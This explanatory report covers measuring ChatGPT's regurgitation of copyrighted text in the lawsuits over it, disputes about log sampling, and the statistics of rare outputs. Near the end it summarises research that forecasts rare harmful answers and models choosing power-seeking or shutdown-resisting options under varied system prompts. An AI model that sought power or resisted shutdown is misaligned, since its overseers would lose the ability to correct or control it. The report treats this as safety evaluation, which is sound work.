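OpenAI's rate for the books is 0.00007%. Its brief mentions the 95 million outputs and the 20 million conversations in the same sentence, and a reader could easily attach the percentage to the wrong one. It is a rate per conversation:

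14 / 20,000,000 = 0.00007%, or one in 1.4 million

Per output, the rate is about a fifth of that, because the average conversation contained 4.75 outputs:

14 / 95,000,000 ≈ 0.000015%, or one in 6.8 million

So OpenAI published the larger of the two figures. For the 24 news cases, the rate per output would be about 0.000025%.

An author would probably calculate the share of the 212 books that had text copied in the sample. That share is 6.6% if each of the 14 passages came from a different book, but 0.5% if they all came from one bestseller.

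The experts found 14 passages from 212 books but only 24 from 10.8 million Times articles, or about 30,000 times as many per book as per article. Books are much longer than articles, and the search for books included near-verbatim copies, but neither difference comes close to explaining so large a gap. Popularity probably explains much of the rest. Many of the books are bestsellers that people quote and discuss online, and users ask about them. By contrast, more than 95% of the articles appeared before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds appeared before 1981.

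OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. If each of them had one conversation, and the mix of requests matched the sample's, these low rates would still imply about 1,200 regurgitations of the publishers' articles and 700 of the authors' books.

### How OpenAI tries to prevent regurgitation

OpenAI attributes the low rates to safeguards at four stages.

The first is deduplication, which removes repeated text from the training data, such as a paragraph quoted in many reviews and blogs. OpenAI was removing exact duplicates by 2019, when it was working on GPT-2. For GPT-3 it added "fuzzy" matching, which also catches near copies, and for later models it looked for phrases that recur inside otherwise different documents.

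OpenAI also adjusts the training itself. It doesn't repeat an excerpt until the model has been trained on the rest of the data. It uses two standard techniques to make the model less likely to fit the quirks of single examples. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay keeps pulling the parameters towards zero.

After this initial training, OpenAI teaches the model to recognize and refuse requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI describes the results as enormously successful, based on its internal evaluations.

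The last safeguard is a filter that checks the model's output as it appears. OpenAI could not compare every answer with the hundreds of billions or trillions of words in its training data, so it uses a Bloom filter, a compact way of testing whether an item is on a list. The filter starts as a long row of zeros. For each text sequence on the list, several formulas convert the sequence into positions in the row, and the filter changes those positions to ones. To check a new sequence, the filter applies the same formulas. If any of the resulting positions holds a zero, the sequence is certainly not on the list. If they all hold ones, it probably is, though other sequences may have changed those positions.

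A Bloom filter therefore never misses a sequence on its list but sometimes blocks one that isn't there. OpenAI ran internal tests to find the training text that its models were most likely to regurgitate, and loaded only that text into the filter. In their motion for sanctions, the publishers describe what seems to be part of this work, saying that OpenAI sorted Times text by its "regurgitation likelihood" and discarded text below a threshold. Text that is not on the list usually passes through, and so may a copy of listed text with one word changed, because the formulas normally convert it into different positions.

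OpenAI presents the 14 cases as evidence that these measures are highly effective, but we can't tell from the count whether they are, because there is no comparison with a version of ChatGPT that lacks them. In the news cases, OpenAI also offers another explanation for the low rate, that people don't use ChatGPT to obtain verbatim copies of old articles. If so, the rate would be low even without safeguards. Counting how often the model refused such requests in the sample, and how often the filter stopped an answer, would help separate the two explanations.

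Conversation logs from before the filter allow a rough comparison. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million of them. Together with the original 20 million, they make 108 million, the size of the larger set, so about four-fifths of the conversations that the authors' expert searched were probably unfiltered. Yet the rate was lower than the one OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million. This gives no sign that the filter made a large difference for these books, but the evidence is weak because the two experts used different methods and the counts are small.

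### What the counts leave out

All these searches were for the plaintiffs' own works, so they would not count a passage from a novelist who is not a plaintiff. The overall rate at which ChatGPT regurgitates copyrighted text must be at least as high as the rate for the plaintiffs' works, and is probably much higher, because the training data contained billions of other works.

They also searched for the wording of those works, which would miss close paraphrases and summaries that follow an article point by point. The publishers complain of close summaries as well as verbatim copying, and the authors object to summaries of their books and outlines for sequels. OpenAI replies that such summaries are no different from those on Wikipedia or Goodreads. Whoever is right, a rate of verbatim copying does not measure how often ChatGPT produces these summaries.

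Web browsing is a separate source of copied text. ChatGPT can turn a user's question into a query for Microsoft's search engine Bing, fetch some of the pages it finds, and write an answer from excerpts. An article found this way may have been published that morning and need not be in the model's training data. If ChatGPT repeats a paragraph of it, the publisher loses as much as it would from a memorized paragraph, even though the model has not memorized it. OpenAI states that the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer.

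The larger set of logs is of little use for studying browsing. It apparently combines the original 20 million conversations with two other collections, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and the News Plaintiffs say that neither of these contains any browsing data. They also allege that OpenAI's deletions and substitutions left too few browsing conversations in the original 20 million. That allegation is part of a wider dispute about how the parties drew the sample.

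The 20 million logs also leave out business use, because they come from the consumer version of ChatGPT. Companies can buy an enterprise version, and software developers can build the models into their own products through an interface called the API. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs and told them that it doesn't control the enterprise logs. Memorized text could appear more or less often in business use. Companies may mostly summarize their own documents, which would lower the rate, but the API gives developers more control over the model's settings, and OpenAI says that the techniques the authors' expert used to provoke copying through the API don't work in ChatGPT.

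Some consumer conversations are gone too. Users had erased these conversations or turned off storage for them, and the News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of them. People who erase conversations or turn off storage may use ChatGPT differently from other users, for example to ask for something they know they shouldn't have. Nobody can now check whether these users received more copied text than others did.

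Finally, the figures are for old models. The Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the seven models the lawsuits cover, released from 2020 (GPT-3) to 2024 (GPT-4o mini). ChatGPT now runs on newer models with different training data and safeguards, and neither side's counts measure how often those models repeat a book or an article.

### Relevant conversations and copied passages

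OpenAI had earlier argued that the logs hardly mattered. When it objected in November 2025 to handing over the 20 million conversations, it stated that the plaintiffs had conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of them were potentially relevant (OpenAI, 2025). That is 200 to 1,200 conversations, or 8 to 50 times the 24 verbatim cases.

The two figures are compatible, because a conversation can be relevant to the lawsuit without containing a copied passage. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a Times investigation, or ChatGPT may attribute an invented story to the paper. The 0.00012% figure covers only verbatim copying that an expert could find, so it is lower than the share of conversations that the publishers might complain about.

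### The plaintiffs' public account

The publishers have not given a higher rate of their own in their public filings. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose. They also asked it to find that the logs show, or would have shown if OpenAI had produced them properly, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of fetched articles. Because they requested this finding as a penalty for OpenAI's conduct in discovery, it would not measure how often either occurs.

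The publishers' September motion for summary judgment largely omits this subject. PPC Land reports that they are pressing their claims about ChatGPT's outputs only against Microsoft for now, because they consider the issue premature against OpenAI until the court decides on sanctions. The motion from the Class Plaintiffs, who are authors, also gives no public figure. It has a section headed with the claim that OpenAI's models reproduce the plaintiffs' material "to End Users", but the text is almost entirely redacted. Elsewhere the plaintiffs quote an OpenAI presentation according to which the training objective made the company's "models want to regurgitate" their training text. The quotation describes a tendency but doesn't give its frequency.

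OpenAI repeated the count of 24 when it opposed the publishers' motion on 23 October, and again said that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The public therefore knows the rates found by the publishers' experts mainly through OpenAI's briefs. OpenAI had good reason to select figures that suit it, but misstating an expert's result would have been risky because the court can read the sealed report.

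## How large must a sample be, and what can distort it?

The rates that experts found in the ChatGPT logs are based on small counts, such as 24 cases in 20 million conversations. Another 20 million conversations by the same users would probably have contained a different number. A larger sample reduces this random error, but it does not correct the errors that occur when a sample leaves out certain users or a search misses some of the cases.

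### How many records to ask for

A lawsuit over song lyrics led to an unusually open argument about sample size. Concord Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in October 2023, and later asked for records of how people used Claude to get lyrics. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of records from September 2023 to March 2024, each containing a prompt and Claude's output. In March 2025 the court ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample of them but did not set its size.

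Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, presented the company's calculation. Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic’s Sampling Proposal*, uses the standard formula for a very large dataset:

n = Z² × (1 − p) / (p × E²)

Here n is the number of records needed, and p is the expected prevalence (the share of records that contain a case). E is the relative margin of error, which is the half-width of the confidence interval divided by the estimated rate. Z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%.

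The formula follows from how much a count varies by chance. A sample of n records contains np cases on average. If the cases are independent, the count's standard deviation, which measures its typical distance from that average, is √(np(1 − p)). About 95% of samples produce a count within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. Dividing 1.96 standard deviations by np gives E, and solving for n gives the formula.

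Both sides agreed to use a confidence level of 95% and a prevalence of 0.006%, or six records in 100,000, but they disagreed about the margin of error, E. Anthropic proposed 25%, for which the formula gives 1,024,365 records, and offered 1 million. The music publishers wanted 5%, and in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), they put the necessary sample at 24.5 million records.

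For a 5% margin, the formula actually gives about 25.6 million. The publishers may have applied a standard correction that slightly reduces the required sample when it is a noticeable share of the whole dataset. It would lower 25.6 million to 24.5 million if the dataset held about 570 million records, which fits Chen's "hundreds of millions".

The publishers said a 25% margin was at the very edge of standard practice. Chen argued that larger samples bring diminishing returns, and cutting the margin to a fifth does take 25 times as many records. Chen also argued that statisticians consider an unnecessarily large sample an unethical waste of resources. This ethical argument comes mostly from research on people and animals, where each extra subject bears some risk. The closest equivalent here is the risk to the privacy of Claude's users.

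At a hearing in May 2025, the publishers' expert accepted margins from 5% to 25%, and Chen accepted 10% to 50%. Both would therefore have accepted any margin from 10%, which requires about 6.4 million records, to 25%, which requires about 1 million. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen chose about 11.3% and ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million records (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions*, 2025). The formula gives 11.3% for exactly 5 million records, so the judge may have chosen that number first and calculated the margin from it.

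An AI error had weakened Anthropic's position. The citation Chen gave for the 25% margin had the wrong title and named authors who had never worked together. Anthropic's lawyers explained that Claude had introduced both errors while formatting the citation, although the link led to a real article. A manual check had missed them. Van Keulen called it "a plain and simple AI hallucination", struck the paragraph that relied on the citation, and considered the damage to the declaration's credibility in the decision. But the arithmetic in the struck paragraph was correct, and the judge used the same formula.

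### Why the number of cases matters most

When cases are rare, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, and the margin depends only on k, the expected number of cases in the sample:

E ≈ 1.96 / √k

At a prevalence of 0.006%, 5 million records should contain 300 cases, which gives a margin of 11.3%. One million should contain 60, which gives 25%. The number of cases needed for a given margin is always the same, but rarer cases take more records to find:

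| Relative margin of error | Cases needed | Records at 0.006% | Records at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 256,000 | 15 million |
| 25% | 61 | 1.02 million | 61 million |
| 11.3% | 301 | 5 million | 301 million |
| 5% | 1,537 | 25.6 million | 1.54 billion |

The size of the full dataset hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so Anthropic was right to reject the argument that 1 million records were too small a fraction of the total.

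The prevalence of 0.006% covered users' requests to Claude for song lyrics, not Claude's reproduction of them. If one request in ten led to a verbatim copy, 5 million records would contain only 30 copies, and the margin of error for copies would be 36%. The publishers accepted 0.006% for the sake of argument but similarly objected that no single prevalence could fit the many kinds of prompts and outputs in the case. They cited an Anthropic founder's use of Claude to search for the publishers' lyrics as an example of something rarer but still important.

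The 0.006% was also an assumption. Chen cited a manual review of some records, which had indicated that requests for lyrics were very rare, but had no pilot sample from which to calculate a rate. Anthropic remarked that the publishers had earlier alleged that "literally millions" of records contained the word "lyric", and were now treating these requests as if they were as rare as lightning strikes. In a dataset of 570 million records, 0.006% is about 34,000. The two figures could both be right if most records containing the word were about something else, such as writing new songs.

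To choose a sample size, the parties therefore had to guess the rate they wanted to measure. If the true prevalence were ten times their guess, 5 million records would contain 3,000 cases and the margin would be 3.6%. If it were a tenth of their guess, there would be 30 cases and a margin of 36%. A tester can avoid the guess by drawing records until a set number of cases has turned up, because the margin depends on that number.

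### The uncertainty in 24 cases

For the 24 verbatim copies that OpenAI's expert found, the short formula gives a margin of 40%. For small counts, statisticians prefer a more exact method based on the Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent rare events occur in a sample. The lower limit of the interval is the average count at which a sample would contain 24 or more cases only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the average count at which it would contain 24 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

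The resulting 95% interval runs from about 15 to 36 cases per 20 million conversations, or from one in 1.3 million to one in 560,000. The interval is so wide that the small difference between OpenAI's expert and the Times' expert is not meaningful. Microsoft's stricter test also left 24 cases, so its relative uncertainty is the same, even though its set of 8.2 million Copilot conversations was less than half as large.

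The interval assumes that cases are independent. This is reasonable for a random sample from tens of billions of conversations, which will rarely include two from the same user. But several copied passages in one conversation would not be independent. If the 24 copies had come in pairs from 12 conversations, they would provide about as much information as 12 independent cases, and the margin would be 57%.

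### Bias in the choice of records

A confidence interval also assumes that every record had the same chance of selection. The music publishers proposed taking Claude records from fixed calendar days before and after they sued. Chen objected that people use Claude differently on weekdays and weekends, that its user base was growing quickly, and that product updates or marketing might have affected those days. The publishers or their agents might also have been testing Claude around the time of the lawsuit.

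Testing of this kind can distort a low rate considerably. The publishers had handed over about 4,700 prompts and outputs from their own investigation. If the full dataset contained 34,000 requests for lyrics, tests on that scale could account for a substantial part of them, depending on when the publishers ran them. Van Keulen required Anthropic to select records at random from the periods before and after the suit. Random selection avoids the problem with fixed days but doesn't remove the publishers' tests from the data.

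The dispute over the ChatGPT logs has lasted longer and is mostly about missing records. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The publishers say they originally requested 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost, and the publishers accepted its proposal of 20 million as a first step. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, 120 million conversations would contain about 144 cases, with a margin of error of 16%, and 1.4 billion would contain about 1,680, with a margin of 5%.

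OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample. In a November letter, OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had cited the *Concord* decision only in the dispute over sample size, not to support handing over every record. In a memorandum the next month, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosing so much private information was out of proportion to the needs of the case. Berg (2026) reports in *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* that District Judge Sidney Stein ruled against the company on 5 January 2026. The ruling affects the quality of the estimate as well as privacy, because if OpenAI had handed over only the conversations that its own search had flagged, the publishers could not have checked what the search had missed.

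### Deleted conversations

The main allegations about the sample are in the publishers' July 2026 motion for sanctions. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the Times sued, even after Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. They also accuse OpenAI of making tens of billions of other conversations unsearchable by compressing them.

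Deletion biases the rate only if the deleted conversations differed from the others. If d is the share of conversations deleted, and copying was r times as common in them as in the rest, then

true rate = rate in the remaining conversations × (1 − d + d × r)

Suppose users had deleted 10% of conversations. If copying was equally common in the deleted conversations, the remaining ones give the right rate. If it was five times as common, the true rate is 1.4 times the measured one (0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4). Sampling more of the remaining conversations, even 1.4 billion of them, would narrow the confidence interval without reducing this bias.

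Wang had suggested that deleted conversations might differ because people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might erase the evidence. In a draft order from June 2025, *[Proposed] Order Re: Conversation Data Sampling* (2025), OpenAI proposed a way to test this. OpenAI would draw two random samples from one month of preserved data, the first from all conversations and the second only from those that users had neither deleted nor held in Temporary Chat, a mode that does not save them. It would then count how many prompts in each sample contained the publishers' names, their web domains or the word "paywall". Each sample would contain 5 million records, a size OpenAI took from *Concord*.

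This design would make a difference hard to detect, because most of the first sample would be the same kind of conversations as the second. Suppose again that 10% of conversations were deleted or temporary, and that the keywords appeared twice as often in those. If the second sample contained 300 matches, the first would contain about 330, and chance alone often produces a gap of 30 between two such counts. A sample drawn only from the deleted and temporary conversations would contain about 600 matches, too large a gap to attribute to chance. The News Plaintiffs report that OpenAI searched one month's data in a court-ordered test of this issue, but the public version of their motion blacks out the results.

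OpenAI had opposed preserving these conversations, arguing that keeping what users wanted to delete, merely to help the publishers' lawsuit, was an "unprecedented" privacy violation and set a "dangerous precedent", according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025). Privacy and measurement do conflict here, because nobody can find out whether deleted conversations differ without keeping some of them for a while. However, the test needs only a random sample and a count of matches.

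### Substitutions, redactions and the older logs

The News Plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI replaced 10% of the sample, or more than two million conversations. They say it replaced over a million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Together, these make up only about 9% of the sample, unless "over a million" means about 1.3 million.

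Replacing this many conversations probably had a limited effect on the overall rate. If all 24 verbatim copies came from the 18 million original conversations, the two million lost ones would have contained another 24 only if copying was nine times as common in them. The effect could be greater for a particular kind of conversation, such as the browsing conversations that the publishers say are underrepresented. But a shortage of those would not necessarily change the measured rate of copying from memory.

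The sample OpenAI delivered in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, which an AI tool had made to protect users' privacy. OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust", but Wang called the data "unusable", according to the motion. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before fact discovery ended, but the publishers complain that it still hid some of their names and web domains.

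Redactions make a search for copied text miss cases, because removing one word splits a copied passage in two. If a tool removes the 31st word of a 60-word passage, it leaves matching runs of 30 and 29 words. Both are shorter than the usual research minimum of about 37 words, so a search using that minimum would not count the passage.

In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 88 million unfiltered conversations and postponed a decision on sanctions, Bloomberg Law reported. The publishers say that OpenAI had removed personal details from 78 million conversations by June 2023, but told the court in 2025 that it would need three to four weeks to remove them from 20 million. OpenAI had argued that these older collections were incomplete and unrepresentative.

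Adding the older logs made the total more than five times as large. If copying were equally common throughout, the margin for verbatim copies would fall from 40% to 17%. But the combined rate mixes filtered conversations with unfiltered ones from an earlier period, in proportions that depend on what OpenAI happened to have stored. Separate rates for the two groups would be less precise but easier to interpret.

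OpenAI answered the sanctions motion in August 2026. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI called the practices in question routine and accused the publishers of mischaracterizing events. No ruling had appeared by early November 2026. If the court grants the motion in full, OpenAI will be unable to rely on the 20 million conversations, however precise a rate they yield.

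### False alarms and missed cases

Even in a perfect sample, an automated detector may flag a harmless conversation, which is a false positive, or miss a real case. When real cases are very rare, false positives can outnumber them even if the false positive rate is low.

Suppose one conversation in a million contains a copied article. A sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 20 cases, and a detector that catches 90% of cases would find about 18. If the detector also wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations, it would produce about 20,000 false alarms. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct, and counting every flag as a real case would give a rate a thousand times too high.

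There is a standard correction for both kinds of mistakes. Let a be the share of conversations that the detector flags, s the share of real cases that it catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. The flags consist of real cases and false alarms:

a = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the true rate gives

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

This works well when cases are common. If 2% of conversations contained a copied article, the same detector would flag 1.898% of them, and the formula would turn this back into 2%. If only one in a million did, the detector would flag 0.10009%, and the formula would subtract the false positive rate of 0.1%. A tester who believed the false positive rate was 0.0999% would calculate about twice the true rate of copying, and one who believed it was 0.1001% would get a negative number. Even if the tester knew the exact false positive rate,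 the number of false alarms in 20 million conversations would vary by chance by about 280 in either direction, about 15 times the number of real cases the detector would find.

Testers therefore examine the flagged conversations again, either by reading them or with a stricter program. Microsoft reduced its 59,545 Copilot matches to 24 in this way. After such a check, the estimate is

number of cases ≈ number flagged × share confirmed / share of cases caught

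In the example, the check confirms 18 of about 20,000 flags. Dividing by 0.9 gives 20 cases, the right answer.

This second step removes false alarms but cannot recover cases that the detector never flagged, so the tester still needs to know what share of cases the detector catches. The tester can measure this by planting known cases in the data. If a tester hides 200 copied passages in the logs and the detector finds 160, it catches about 80%, with a 95% interval from roughly 74% to 85%. If the search by OpenAI's expert caught 80% of verbatim copies, the 24 confirmed cases would mean there were about 30 in the sample.

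The share of copies that a detector misses in a test depends on which passages the tester plants. A detector may find nearly every exact copy of 100 words but miss most copies with a changed word or a redaction. Experts who define a copy differently will therefore also disagree about how many copies their detectors miss.

### Checking likely conversations more heavily

Careful checking takes time, and in a simple random sample most of it goes to conversations about recipes and homework. Testers can instead divide the conversations into groups, check a larger share of the groups where cases are likely, and correct for the unequal treatment afterwards. This is called stratified sampling. The overall rate is the sum over all groups of

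(group's share of all conversations) × (cases found in the group / conversations checked in the group)

In an invented set of 10 million conversations, a keyword search finds 100,000 that mention a newspaper or contain a long pasted passage. These 100,000 contain 900 copied articles, and the other 9.9 million contain 100, so the true rate is one in 10,000. The tester has time to check 200,000 conversations.

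A simple random sample of that size usually contains between 12 and 29 cases. Each case stands for 50 in the full set, so the estimate of the total may range from 600 to 1,450. With the same amount of work, the tester could instead check all 100,000 likely conversations and a random 100,000 of the rest. Checking the whole first group finds all 900 of its cases, with no sampling error. The sample from the rest usually contains between zero and three cases, each of which stands for 99, so the estimate of the total then falls between 900 and about 1,200.

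The tester would find about 901 cases in 200,000 conversations and, without the weights, would report a rate of 0.45%, which is 45 times the true rate.

Van Keulen's sample in *Concord* also needs weights, because half of its 5 million records come from the 27 days before the publishers sued and half from the 156 days afterwards. If people used Claude equally often every day, the first period would account for only about 15% of all records. Suppose requests for lyrics made up 0.01% of records before the suit and 0.005% after it. A simple average over the sample would give 0.0075%, but the rate for the whole period would be about 0.0057%.

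The equal split gives the overall estimate a margin of about 14%, wider than the court's 11.3%, under the same assumption about daily use. But it allows a better comparison of the two periods. The earlier period contributes 150 expected cases to the sample that the judge ordered, for a margin of 16%, whereas it would contribute only about 44 to a simple random sample of 5 million, for a margin of 29%.

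A later order in the litigation over lyrics combines random selection with keywords. Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic must keep 250 million randomly selected records from before 28 January and another 250 million from between that date and 24 March. It must also keep any records from that time that contain certain terms relevant to the dispute. An expert could search all the records with those terms and use the random ones to estimate how many cases the terms miss. Most of the uncertainty can come from those missed cases, because each one found in the random records may represent many others, and finding none does not mean that none exist.

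## How can a rate be estimated when the sample contains no cases?

When a test finds no harmful outputs, the margin-of-error formula for small rates can't be used, because it divides by the square root of the number of cases, which is zero. The result still limits how high the true rate can plausibly be. A model that produced a harmful output once in ten tries would almost never produce 1,000 harmless ones in a row. Researchers have also developed methods for estimating rates far too low to produce a case in a sample of practical size, but these methods require stronger assumptions about the model and its users.

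### The rule of three

If the true rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of finding no cases in n tries is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 300 clean tries the upper limit is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. A limit of one in a million requires 3 million clean tries. The exact formula requires slightly fewer. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies it to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text and calculates that 2,995 clean documents put the limit below 0.1%.

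The true rate could be anywhere from zero to the limit of 3/n, so the limit is not a best guess at the rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact interval always starts at zero when no harmful output has appeared. A clean test therefore can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails slightly less often than the limit.

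The tester also has to fix the number of tries in advance and report the result whatever it is. If a model's true rate is 0.1%, a test of 3,000 outputs will find no harmful ones about 5% of the time. A developer who ran that test 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one such result, and could then report only that test, with a limit that looks sound but isn't valid.

### No copies in 68,000 outputs

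OpenAI reports a sample with no cases in its brief against the news publishers. Its expert randomly selected 710 of the publishers' articles, used prompts about them to test the GPT models at issue in the lawsuits, and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the regurgitation rate for such prompts is 3/68,000, or about 0.0044%.

That is about 37 times the rate of 0.00012% that OpenAI's expert found in the ChatGPT logs, so finding no cases doesn't show that copying is rarer than it was in the logs. At the rate in the logs, 68,000 outputs would contain 0.08 cases on average, and the study would find none 92% of the time. Even at ten times that rate, it would find none 44% of the time.

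The limit of 0.0044% also assumes that the 68,000 outputs were independent, but there were about 96 of them for each article. Whether a model copies an article depends largely on whether it has memorized it. If it has not, 96 prompts about that article provide no more information than one. In the extreme case, where a model always copies memorized articles and never copies others, the study is effectively a test of 710 articles. The upper limit is then 3/710, or about 0.42% of articles, which would be roughly 45,000 of the 10.8 million works in the news cases.

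The truth probably lies between these extremes, because a model may copy a memorized article in only some of its answers. Suppose it copies each affected article with the same probability on every try, and the 68,000 outputs were spread evenly over the 710 articles:

| Chance of copying an affected article, per output | Chance that 96 outputs reveal it | Upper limit on affected articles | Upper limit on the rate per output |
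|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 0.42% | 0.042% |
| 1% | 62% | 0.68% | 0.0068% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 4.6% | 0.0046% |

Statisticians call this clustering and often express its cost as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of outputs per article, and ρ measures how alike the results for one article are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different articles) to 1 (identical). With m = 96 and ρ = 0.1, the 68,000 outputs give about as much information as 6,500 independent ones, and the upper limit is 0.046%. A tester normally estimates ρ from the data, but can't do so here because every result was the same. The tester therefore can't tell from this study which row of the table applies.

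### Forecasting from near misses

Counting copies in 96 outputs can't distinguish an article that the model would copy once in 10,000 tries from one it would copy once in a trillion, because both would almost certainly yield zero copies. A researcher who can see token probabilities can tell them apart without sampling by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens, as Hayes and colleagues do. OpenAI can see these probabilities for its own models and could run the calculation for all 710 articles.

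Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use such near misses to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. In a larger set of queries, the highest elicitation probability will usually be higher, because there are more chances to include an unusually effective query. Their method predicts how fast it rises:

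1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, note the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of those shares.
5. Extend the line to the size of the planned deployment.

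The fitted line is

log(share of queries scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b

The top query among n has a share of about 1/n, so its predicted score is

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. If we convert scores back into probabilities, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 10⁻⁶ in 100 queries and 10⁻⁵ in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5, and the method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a sixth:

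| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 780 | forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the largest of many independent values approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. They choose it partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, so the assumption needs testing on data.

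### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers then measured how likely four Claude models were to answer with one particular harmful sentence per topic, or with a keyword from it. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against separate sets of up to 90,000.

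They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so that ordinary queries determine the forecast for extreme ones. The errors below are average errors on a logarithmic scale, converted into factors:

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
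| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

The typical error, a factor of 47, is large, but the probabilities spanned many orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the typical error of 47 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer can't tell beforehand whether its own forecast will be within a factor of ten.

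The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time.

The exact-sentence measure misses harmful answers with different wording. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. The typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5. However, 100 samples are too few to measure a probability much below 1%, so the possible error was smaller than in the forecasts for the exact sentence.

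The researchers also tried the method on misaligned behavior, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and measured how likely the model was to choose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions under each one. When no test prompt had made that answer more likely than not, the method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

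The method has been tested only on deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test set. Jones and colleagues think it could extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. Because the method fits a line to only the ten highest scores, a few unusual queries can change the line's slope, and the resulting error grows the further the line is extended.

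### Importance sampling

Forecasting requires an elicitation probability for every test query, and estimating small probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. Importance sampling reduces the number needed. The tester draws answers from a different model that produces the harmful ones more often, then corrects for the change by weighting each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the substitute.

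In an invented example, a model has two possible harmful answers to a request, A and B, with a combined probability of one in 10,000. A substitute model gives a harmful answer half the time:

| Answer | Probability in the original | Probability in the substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00009 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.00005 |
| Any harmless answer | 0.9999 | 0.5 | not needed |

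Suppose ten draws from the substitute yield A three times, B twice and a harmless answer five times. We add up the weights of the harmful answers and divide by the number of draws:

(3 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.00005 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 0.0001

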